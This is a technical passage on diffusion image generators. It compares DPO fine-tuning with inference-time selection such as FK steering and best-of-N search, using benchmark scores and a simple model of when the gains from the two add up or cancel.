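Selection has an advantage over a ready-made rewriter on a tuned generator because it scores the images that this generator makes. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a form of selection called FK steering on generators with and without DPO tuning. FK steering starts several images at once. At a few points during denoising, it predicts each finished image and scores the prediction. It then resamples the group, so promising images get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

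The method is designed to sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$, where $p$ is the distribution of the generator in use. This is the optimal solution to KL-regularized reward maximization with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The experiments used four images, ImageReward scores and $\lambda = 10$, so an image whose best predicted reward so far was 0.2 higher than another's was about 7.4 times as likely to be copied.

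| Generator | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| With DPO | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| With steering | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| With both | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.276 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| With DPO | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| With steering | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |
| With both | 0.676 | 1.198 | 0.317 |

On GenEval, the gains from DPO and steering add up almost exactly. On Stable Diffusion XL, DPO alone raised the score by 0.024, steering alone by 0.092, and the two together by 0.118. The 0.118 gain is based on a combined score of 0.676, but the paper's text gives 0.65. For the older generator, the text gives 0.56 instead of 0.575. If the text is right, DPO added almost nothing to steering on Stable Diffusion XL and about 0.01 on the older generator.

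Combining DPO with steering scored no higher on ImageReward than steering alone, and on Stable Diffusion XL it scored clearly lower. But the combination scored higher on HPS, which was not used for steering, with both generators. This may be because DPO taught the generators something that HPS measures and ImageReward doesn't.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) also applied selection to a DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion XL. It searched through random starting noises, using about as much compute as generating 32 ordinary images, and ranked the results by aesthetics, CLIP and PickScore. DPO had raised PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and the search raised it to 23.54, though this second gain partly reflects the use of PickScore in the ranking. The results show that selection can still improve a DPO-tuned generator, but the published comparison doesn't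 include search on the original generator, so it can't show whether the gains from DPO and search add together.

### When the gains add, overlap or cancel

The earlier figures for best-of-$N$ show how the outcome can depend on the number of images. For normally distributed rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the best image scores $\mu + c_N s$ on average, where $c_N$ is 1.03 for four images, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. If tuning raises the mean by $\Delta$ and reduces the standard deviation from $s$ to $s'$, using both methods beats selection alone by

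$$\Delta - c_N\,(s-s').$$

Suppose tuning raises the average reward by 0.3 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.4. It then adds 0.20 to the reward of the best of four images and 0.08 to that of the best of 50, but lowers that of the best of 1,000 by 0.02. The gains from tuning and from picking the best image add fully only if tuning leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

This could explain the ImageReward results, although the steering study doesn't report how much DPO reduced the spread. It also fits the evidence on GRPO. The Flow-GRPO model kept its lead over the original generator when Zhang and Liu selected from 32 images, but lost it in Wang and Ying's best-of-128 test on harder prompts. Selecting from a tuned generator therefore works well with a few images, but a developer who can generate hundreds should test the original generator too.

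A better search doesn't necessarily change this. Bhatnagar's search near promising noises produced a correct image for 60.6% of prompts on the untuned generator. That was only 1.8 points better than plain best-of-16, a difference within the margin of error, and 7.5 points below a single image from the Flow-GRPO model. Improving the average image before selection can help more, as LeNO's noise correction did when followed by best-of-50.

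A learned noise correction could also work less well once the generator's weights change, as Golden Noise's poor transfer to SDXL-Turbo suggests. It seems safer to train the correction after fine-tuning, or at least to retest it then.
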